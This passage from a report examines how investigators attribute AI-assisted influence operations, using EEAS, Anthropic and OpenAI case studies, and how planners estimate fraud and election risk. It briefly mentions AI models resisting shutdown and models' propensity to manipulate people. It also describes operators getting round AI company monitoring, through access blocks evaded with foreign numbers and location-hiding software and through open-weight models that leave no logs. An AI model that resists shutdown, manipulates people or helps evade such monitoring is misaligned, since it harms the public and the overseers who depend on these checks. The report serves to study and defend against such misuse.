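Different actors can also share a supplier. The EEAS found a network of fake X accounts that amplified both Matryoshka and Spamouflage, a China-aligned operation. The accounts seemed to work from lists of posts to boost, so the EEAS thinks different customers can hire the same network. Treating shared amplifiers as proof of common control would therefore wrongly attribute both operations to one actor.

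Grouping also helps prevent double counting. Matryoshka is also known as Operation Overload, and Storm-1516 as CopyCop and False Façade. EU DisinfoLab's *Building a common operational picture of FIMI* (2026) says that confusion about how operations are related leads to duplicate reports and an exaggerated impression of their scale. CheckFirst's *A collective approach to documenting the supply chain of disinformation* describes how seven organisations, including the EEAS and VIGINUM, pooled their knowledge of five sets to reduce this confusion.

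### What the EEAS could attribute in 2025

The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China. It couldn't establish who was behind the other 65%, about 350 incidents, though they showed signs of coordination with channels it had already tied to Russia or China.

The attributed incidents probably aren't typical of the rest. Foreign ministries and state broadcasters publish under their own names, so their part in an incident is easy to identify, whereas covert networks are designed to hide who runs them. The ratio of 29 to 6 is therefore a poor guide to how the remaining incidents divide between Russia and China. The figures also don't show that other countries were inactive, because the EEAS concentrated on these two.

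The EEAS had the same difficulty with individual channels. It describes 91% of the roughly 3,000 most active ones as unattributed, though a chart in the same report puts the figure at 86%. The EEAS could not name the party responsible for about two-thirds of the incidents, though Kaja Kallas's statement in the foreword that "we know who our enemies are" may be true of the EU's main adversaries.

### Why "aligned with" is weaker than "directed by"

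"Aligned with" describes whose interests a campaign serves or whose messages it repeats. "Directed by" means that someone gave instructions, so that claim needs evidence such as orders, payments or a chain of command. A website might repeat Russian claims because Moscow pays it to, because the owner believes them, or because they attract visitors and advertising, and its articles could look the same in each case.

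One man in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce false news that favoured the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Some of his stories also suited India's interests. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid him, and no evidence of Indian involvement. Investigators who looked only at whose interests the stories served would have suspected both the party and India.

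In Kenya, a single user had Claude write batches of 50 tweets that praised a minister and attacked the opposition. The user also used the same template to advertise shops. The tweets plausibly served the ruling coalition, but the shop advertising suggests the user may have been a freelance marketer with a private client. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement.

There was stronger evidence of who directed a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. Its operator kept a file of standing instructions that named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence. The file is much better evidence than a shared political opinion, but it doesn't by itself prove that those officials ordered anything, since a contractor might name them while looking for business.

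A foreign account's support for a campaign proves even less about who is behind it. In a monitoring template, EU DisinfoLab (2026) reminds analysts that "endorsement is not attribution". If a Russian embassy shared the minister's video, that would show the embassy found it useful, not that Russia had made it.

### What AI companies can see

Outside researchers usually see a campaign only after its operators publish something, but an AI company can watch the operators prepare it. The company's logs may contain prompts in the operators' own language, internal documents and instructions about what to hide. In one case in OpenAI's June 2026 report, users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to keep their operation from being discovered.

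Some users reveal their identities more directly. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so three Iranian operations used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. But the users repeatedly mentioned their institutions and jobs in their conversations with Claude, and some of their documents carried official branding. Anthropic compared these details with public information about the people involved before it named three state-aligned propaganda bodies.

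Google can see more of an attacker's activity than a company that only runs a chatbot. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins. Google can therefore look for the same attacker in a chatbot's logs and on a victim's network.

### From a Claude account to a French agency

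One of Anthropic's cases shows how much of a campaign can be traced from account logs. An operator used Claude to write news articles and to rewrite real ones with a political slant. The prompts specified a fixed format with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. The articles appeared under the names of invented journalists on about 70 websites made to look like local newsrooms. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

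Anthropic traced a network of websites and fake X accounts to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operators had registered the sites' domains from France over ten weeks in the summer of 2025, and the sites all ran behind a single web deployment. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. More than 250 fake X accounts, most of them created in June and July, promoted the articles. These records let investigators connect the sites to one operator's account.

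Anthropic could not identify the customer. The sites sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, which suggests a commercial service more than a political cause. Articles about Congo typically supported its government, and most of the fake accounts that followed the network in its first weeks had ties to the country. Anthropic suspects one or more customers had a stake in the conflict, but found no evidence that any government directed the work. Only 318 of the articles, under 4%, were about Congo, so the subject matter alone is weak evidence of who was paying.

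Anthropic published a sample of the websites and the identifier they shared, so others can check whether the sites belong together. It did not publish the evidence that ties the Claude account to the company LKM, so readers have to trust Anthropic on that connection.

### The limits of company reports

AI companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases, nine of which were influence operations, are notable examples rather than typical misuse. These cases therefore can't show what share of campaigns comes from Russia or from advertising agencies.

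Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can't directly observe content after it goes live, so it relies on public sources and other companies' data from then on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages. The television station KERO reports that many of the networks OpenAI described in October 2025 combined ChatGPT with other models, such as Claude or DeepSeek.

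The biggest gap in tracing campaigns involves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If an operator runs one on a private computer, the developer receives no logs. Operators who worry about exposure have good reason to do this, so those described in company reports may be less careful than average.

Outsiders can rarely check a company's conclusions, because the most important evidence is in private conversations. A case in the Central African Republic was an exception. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, tipped off Anthropic about an operation using a local radio station, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. The Kenyan investigation began with a tip from OpenAI. Tips between AI companies help them find operations, but are not independent reviews of the final conclusions.

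Even with good logs, investigators may not be able to tell who is behind a campaign. OpenAI was confident that the users promoting the Burke Institute were in Russia. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it couldn't determine whether they were working with those users or knew about them.

### False flags and wrong names

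In a false flag operation, the attacker tries to make someone else look responsible. Spamouflage does this to critics of the Chinese government. According to the EEAS, fake accounts first pose as a dissident and publish false allegations. Other accounts send them to government bodies, and a third group demands action against the dissident. In one case, an AI-assisted video made a dissident appear to accuse the Spanish government and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders of corruption.

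AI makes false flags easier. An operator can tell a model to add signs of Russian to a text as well as to remove them. A mistake like "the Svetofor coalition" is weaker evidence than it would once have been, because someone could have planted it. Faking a trail of servers and payments usually takes more work, though hiring a bot network that a rival already uses might be fairly easy.

False flags don't require AI. In October 2020, American voters received threatening emails made to look as if they came from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. US officials publicly blamed Iran within days. Thirteen months later, prosecutors charged two Iranians who had worked for the company now called Emennet Pasargad, which the EU sanctioned in 2026.

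A wrong attribution can do lasting damage. If the government blamed Russia for the minister's video and a local prankster later confessed, many people would doubt its next warning about Russia. The Kremlin would also benefit, because Russian channels already claim that Ukraine stages attacks to frame Russia. If the government blamed an innocent marketing firm, the firm could lose its customers before it cleared its name. While investigators pursued the wrong party, the real culprit could try again.

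Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks, especially just before an election. The government could avoid much of this problem by announcing only what it knows. It could say that the video is fake and that sixty accounts worked together to spread it, while leaving open who directed them.

### What sanctions and indictments require

A platform can remove a network without knowing who directs it, because evidence that the accounts are fake and coordinated is usually enough under its rules.

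To impose EU sanctions, governments must identify a person or organisation that meets the legal criteria, and all member states must agree. The EEAS describes this as a political and administrative process that relies on attribution, intelligence and diplomatic judgement. The EU doesn't publish a numerical confidence threshold for these cases. Those sanctioned can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which check whether it has a solid factual basis.

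The EU has targeted more than 200 people and organisations for information manipulation under three sets of sanctions. Those sanctioned include John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia whom researchers have linked to Storm-1516, the operation they also linked to the Talarico video. Yet the EEAS still lists Storm-1516 as unattributed. Governments can evidently be sure enough about one participant to sanction him without establishing who directs the operation.

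Criminal charges require evidence that a particular person committed a particular offence. Much information manipulation is legal, so prosecutors have to look for crimes such as fraud, hacking or illegal financing. In the United States, a grand jury can indict someone if it finds probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. An indictment is therefore a serious accusation, but it does not prove that the accused committed the offence.

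Foreign defendants seldom appear in court, so the evidence against them often goes untested. In 2018, US prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, over interference in the 2016 election. One of the companies, Concord Management, sent lawyers to fight the case. Prosecutors dropped the charges against it in March 2020, weeks before the trial. They argued that a trial risked exposing sensitive information and that a company with no presence in the United States would probably escape punishment even if convicted.

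## How planners estimate likelihood and damage

Investigators can take months to establish who ran a campaign, but companies and governments have to decide in advance how much to spend on preventing one. They need at least a rough estimate of how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Published rankings and scores are hard to compare because some measure how worried people are, while others measure how serious an incident looks or what an AI model can do.

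### Surveys of concern

The best-known ranking is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. The Forum surveyed academics, executives, officials and others in its network in August and September 2025, and used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses. Respondents first chose which of 33 global risks was most likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2026. They then rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten years.

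The June 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. They rated the severity of 24 AI risks over five years, with each expert rating only the risks they knew about. They also named the three risks that concerned them most.

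| Survey | What respondents judged | Result for misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026 | 5th of 33, chosen by 7% |
| World Economic Forum | Severity over two years | 2nd |
| World Economic Forum | Severity over ten years | 4th |
| Delphi study | Severity of unintended false information from AI | 5th of 24, with 3.44 out of 5 |
| Delphi study | Top three concerns | Deliberate disinformation 3rd, chosen by 22.1% |

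The 7% in the first row is about 90 people. The Forum's category covers all misinformation, whether or not AI produced it. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is a separate risk that ranked 30th in the two-year outlook, and the Forum suggests that some respondents may have counted such outcomes under misinformation. AI-generated misinformation could therefore fall under either misinformation, which ranked second, or the 30th-ranked risk.

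Misinformation's rank can also change simply because another risk moves up or down. Misinformation led the two-year list in the previous two reports and fell to second because "geoeconomic confrontation", which includes sanctions and trade restrictions, rose eight places to first. Respondents ranked geoeconomic confrontation 19th over ten years, so the year's news probably had a large influence on the two-year ranking.

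The World Economic Forum's survey measures how concerned respondents are about each risk. According to the Forum, the severity scores are simple averages of ratings from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Nobody defined a 4 in deaths, money or lost votes, so we can't check in 2028 whether the respondents were right. The survey is better evidence of which risks influential people will want to spend money on than of how much harm those risks will cause.

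The Delphi study came closer to estimating harm, because its experts assigned probabilities to defined levels of damage. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. For example, an expert might give 5 points to negligible, 12 to minor, 30 to substantial, 40 to severe and 13 to catastrophic:

(5 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 40 × 4 + 13 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.44

That is also the panel's average for false information, which ranked fifth. The highest average for any risk was only slightly higher, at 3.49.

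The average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes could be. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" damage scores 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic damage. The first would cost between $1 million and $100 million, while the second would have a 50% chance of costing over $100 billion.

The panel estimated a 12.8% chance that false information would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The researchers describe such figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do, and that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

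The category behind the 12.8% figure covered only AI systems that mislead people inadvertently. Deliberate campaigns and fraud were separate categories, so the minister's faked video and the call to the machinery maker's clerk would both fall outside it. Many news reports will probably still describe the result as a finding about disinformation.

### Severity scales

Security agencies have actual incidents to assess, but they mostly sort them into broad levels. In its August 2025 methodology, ENISA (2025) rates an event's relevance to the EU as high, medium or low, depending on whether it could have a significant, moderate or minor effect on the EU's resilience and on the trustworthiness of its digital services. ENISA gives no figures for the boundaries between levels, and says its annual threat report relies partly on "unaided expert judgement".

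ENISA separately grades the evidence, using a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. These grades measure confidence rather than damage, so a confirmed report of an attack on a village library's website could be graded A1 and still have low relevance.

Counting incidents doesn't measure damage. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attacks that flood websites with traffic made up 51.3% of the 8,257 incidents ENISA analysed, yet operators in critical sectors call them "noise". Financially motivated incidents were about 29% of the total, but ENISA judged them the most damaging in the short term.

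The counts are also an unreliable guide to likelihood. Boutemeur and colleagues warn that more reports of a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than more attacks. Espionage campaigns typically become public six months to more than four years after they happen, so planners who rely on last year's incidents will underestimate espionage.

Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, reports that ENISA also rated the overall threat level for 2025 and 2026 as "substantial". A company can't use this one-word rating to choose between fraud training and a new firewall, though it may help a minister explain a budget.

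Full Fact and the University of Westminster focused on consequences when they classified the 112 AI-related claims mentioned earlier. According to Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, 94 of the claims were substantially false or misleading and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The analysts then judged whether each claim could contribute to harm in any of eight fields, including violent unrest, financial scams, public health and political attitudes.

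The 46 claims with substantive potential for harm had 58 possible outcomes in total, because some could do more than one kind of damage. The classification helps planners decide who should respond, such as a health agency for a false cure or the police for a scam. It doesn't give the probability or size of each outcome. A possible riot and a possible slight drop in support for climate policy can each count as one outcome affecting a large part of society.

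### Capability thresholds

AI developers have to assess a model before anyone has misused it, so many measure what it can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Developers can instead set a threshold for risk itself by estimating likelihood and damage, but Raman and colleagues note that for rare disasters such estimates may give only a very broad range.

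Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among these capabilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking it and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

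The change matters because a tracked category can delay a model's release, while an investigation starts only after people have begun using the model. If distribution is the main obstacle for influence operations, as the sceptics argue, a more persuasive model would add little, and OpenAI's decision is easier to defend. The decision is harder to defend for long conversations, in which AI now persuades better than professional canvassers.

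Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described this threshold as exploratory. To test manipulation, its researchers record volunteers' attitudes, randomly assign each volunteer to a model or to a comparison group without AI, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. They assess both efficacy, meaning how well a model manipulates people, and propensity, meaning how often it tries to.

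Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, supports some of the changes but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. It is separate from the code on marking AI content.

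OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI took on a duty to assess manipulation about three months after it dropped persuasion from its own list. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025 whether or not a developer signs, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The code doesn't set a numerical limit on manipulation. Each developer generally has to define its own measurable levels of risk, so two companies could test equally persuasive models and reach different conclusions.

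Even a well-chosen threshold is a poor guide to how much damage to expect. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, a chatbot was far more persuasive in one open conversation than when it had to wait for the topic to come up. A capability test would detect the effect of the open conversation, but a planner needs to know which situation voters will be in. These thresholds also miss most payment fraud, because a criminal with a cloned voice needs to persuade only one clerk.

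### An expected-loss estimate for a payments team

A company can estimate its fraud risk more directly. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose a payments team faces 50 targeted attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $140,000:

50 × 1% × $140,000 = $70,000 a year

AI could change any of the three inputs. Cheaper messages would lead to more attempts, more convincing messages would raise the success rate, and a fake video call might help a criminal ask for a larger sum. The table varies each input in turn, then combines the changes. The last column shows the savings from a call-back rule, assuming the rule stops 80% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed.

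| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss | Saved by call-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 1% | $140,000 | $70,000 | $56,000 |
| Three times as many attempts | 150 | 1% | $140,000 | $210,000 | $168,000 |
| More convincing messages | 50 | 1.8% | $140,000 | $126,000 | $100,800 |
| Larger sums requested | 50 | 1% | $280,000 | $140,000 | $112,000 |
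| All three changes | 150 | 1.8% | $280,000 | $756,000 | $604,800 |
| More attempts, but warier staff | 150 | 0.5% | $140,000 | $105,000 | $84,000 |

The 1.8% is based on the increase in clicks that personalised AI emails produced in the German university trial, though payments might rise by more or less than clicks. The tripling of attempts is only an assumption.

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, modest changes compound quickly. With all three changes, the expected loss is almost 11 times the starting figure, though no input more than triples. In the last row, attempts triple but the loss rises by only half, because staff may get better at refusing fraud as they see more of it.

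The company can decide on the call-back rule without knowing which row is right. If the checks take $2,000 of staff time a year, the rule saves more than it costs in every row. It would break even if the company expected only one $140,000 fraud every 56 years without it. The estimate matters more for an expensive measure, such as a $100,000 voice detection system. Even if that system also stopped 80% of frauds, it would cost more than it saved at the starting point and in the last row, and would barely break even with more convincing messages.

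The success rate is the hardest input to estimate from a company's own records. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of no losses in 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the true rate is 5%, the chance is still about 8%. A team that had no losses last year therefore can't rule out a 5% rate, which would mean an expected loss of $350,000. Its records also include only the attempts that somebody noticed.

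The average loss can mislead as well. An average of $140,000 could come from 99 frauds of $40,000 and one of $10 million. Most companies would never suffer the large one, and would conclude from experience that fraud costs much less on average than it does. A small firm might not survive a $10 million loss, so it has good reason to limit single payments or buy insurance even if the expected saving looks poor.

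### Why the same calculation fails for an election authority

Suppose that the evening before an election, a recording in the election chief's cloned voice tells people in one town that their polling station has moved. The election authority could try the same formula, but it would have trouble estimating every term.

It isn't clear what to count as an attempt, because one recording might circulate in 400 slightly different versions. Success could mean that someone believes the recording, goes to the wrong building or fails to vote. Past frequency is also a poor guide to likelihood. A payments team may face an attempt every week, but a major election comes once every few years, and an attacker can wait for the closest one.

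The size of the loss is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose 300 people go to the wrong polling place and 120 of them give up without voting. The election authority then knows how many votes were lost, but the damage depends on the margin of victory. In a race decided by 20,000 votes, those 120 people lost their say, but the winner would have been the same. If the margin was 50, the town may need a new election, and many voters may not accept the winner.

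The authority could assign a dollar value to each lost vote, but the recording's rank among other risks would depend on the value chosen. At $100 a vote, the recording did $12,000 of damage and would rank below a $200,000 computer failure. At $10,000 a vote, it did $1.2 million of damage and would rank above that failure. Choosing the value is a political judgement that evidence about AI cannot settle.

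The Delphi study had to make such a judgement to compare its 24 risks. Its scale rates election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns as "minor", the same level as financial losses of $10,000 to $1 million. Systematic voter suppression is one level higher, alongside harms that cause 1 to 99 deaths. The researchers concede that different kinds of harm at the same level may not be equivalent. Many people would object to treating interference in a national election as comparable to the machinery maker's loss of €400,000.

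An authority can report each kind of damage in its own unit instead of converting them all to a common one: votes not cast, hours of staff time, calls to the helpline, and the share of voters who say they trust the count. This lets elected officials see what they are weighing, though it doesn't produce a single ranking.

### Scenarios, exercises and prepared statements

Election planners can choose several plausible events and work out what they would do in each, instead of calculating an expected loss. They then look for measures that would help in most of them. For example, a list of direct phone numbers for local officials is useful whether the problem is a cloned voice, a hacked website or a flood.

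An exercise tests a response plan by having people act it out. In November 2023, ENISA and the EU institutions rehearsed their response to cyber incidents before the 2024 European elections. The following month, Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, ran an exercise for election officials that included deepfakes, one of them of Fontes himself.

Organisers can use an exercise to find delays that no risk score would reveal. In the polling station example, they might play the recording at 6 p.m. A journalist calls at 6.40, and staff confirm within ten minutes that the station hasn't moved. But only the director, who is on a plane, can approve a post on the authority's website. The denial appears at 9.10, more than three hours after the recording. The authority could let a deputy approve urgent corrections, then repeat the exercise to see how much time this saves.

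Prepared statements save more time. Before the election, lawyers and managers can approve a text such as "Polling stations in [town] have not moved and are open from [time] to [time]," so staff only have to check the facts and fill in the blanks. Like any denial, the statement should be dated, appear on the authority's own website and contain no guesses about who made the recording.

At least one scenario should use a recording that turns out to be genuine. For example, a polling station might really have flooded, and the election chief might have told a local radio station before telling the press office. Staff who have practised only with deepfakes may deny a true announcement and send voters to a locked building.

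Planners also have to decide when to stay silent. If only 40 people have heard a false recording, a national denial would draw thousands more people's attention to it, whereas a notice at the polling station might be enough. In Canada, a panel of five senior civil servants has been responsible for a similar decision since 2019. During a federal election campaign, they judge whether an incident threatens the country's ability to hold a free and fair election, and if it does, they inform the public. They made no announcement in the 2019 or 2021 elections.

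Exercises don't show how likely an event is, and participants who expect a fake will probably react faster than they would on an ordinary evening. A dramatic deepfake can also draw attention away from crude tricks, which were far more common in the 2024 elections. Organisers can test whether the deepfake changes the response by replacing the cloned voice with a typed message that makes the same false claim. If staff respond the same way and take as long, the authority will gain more from faster approval than from a voice detector.
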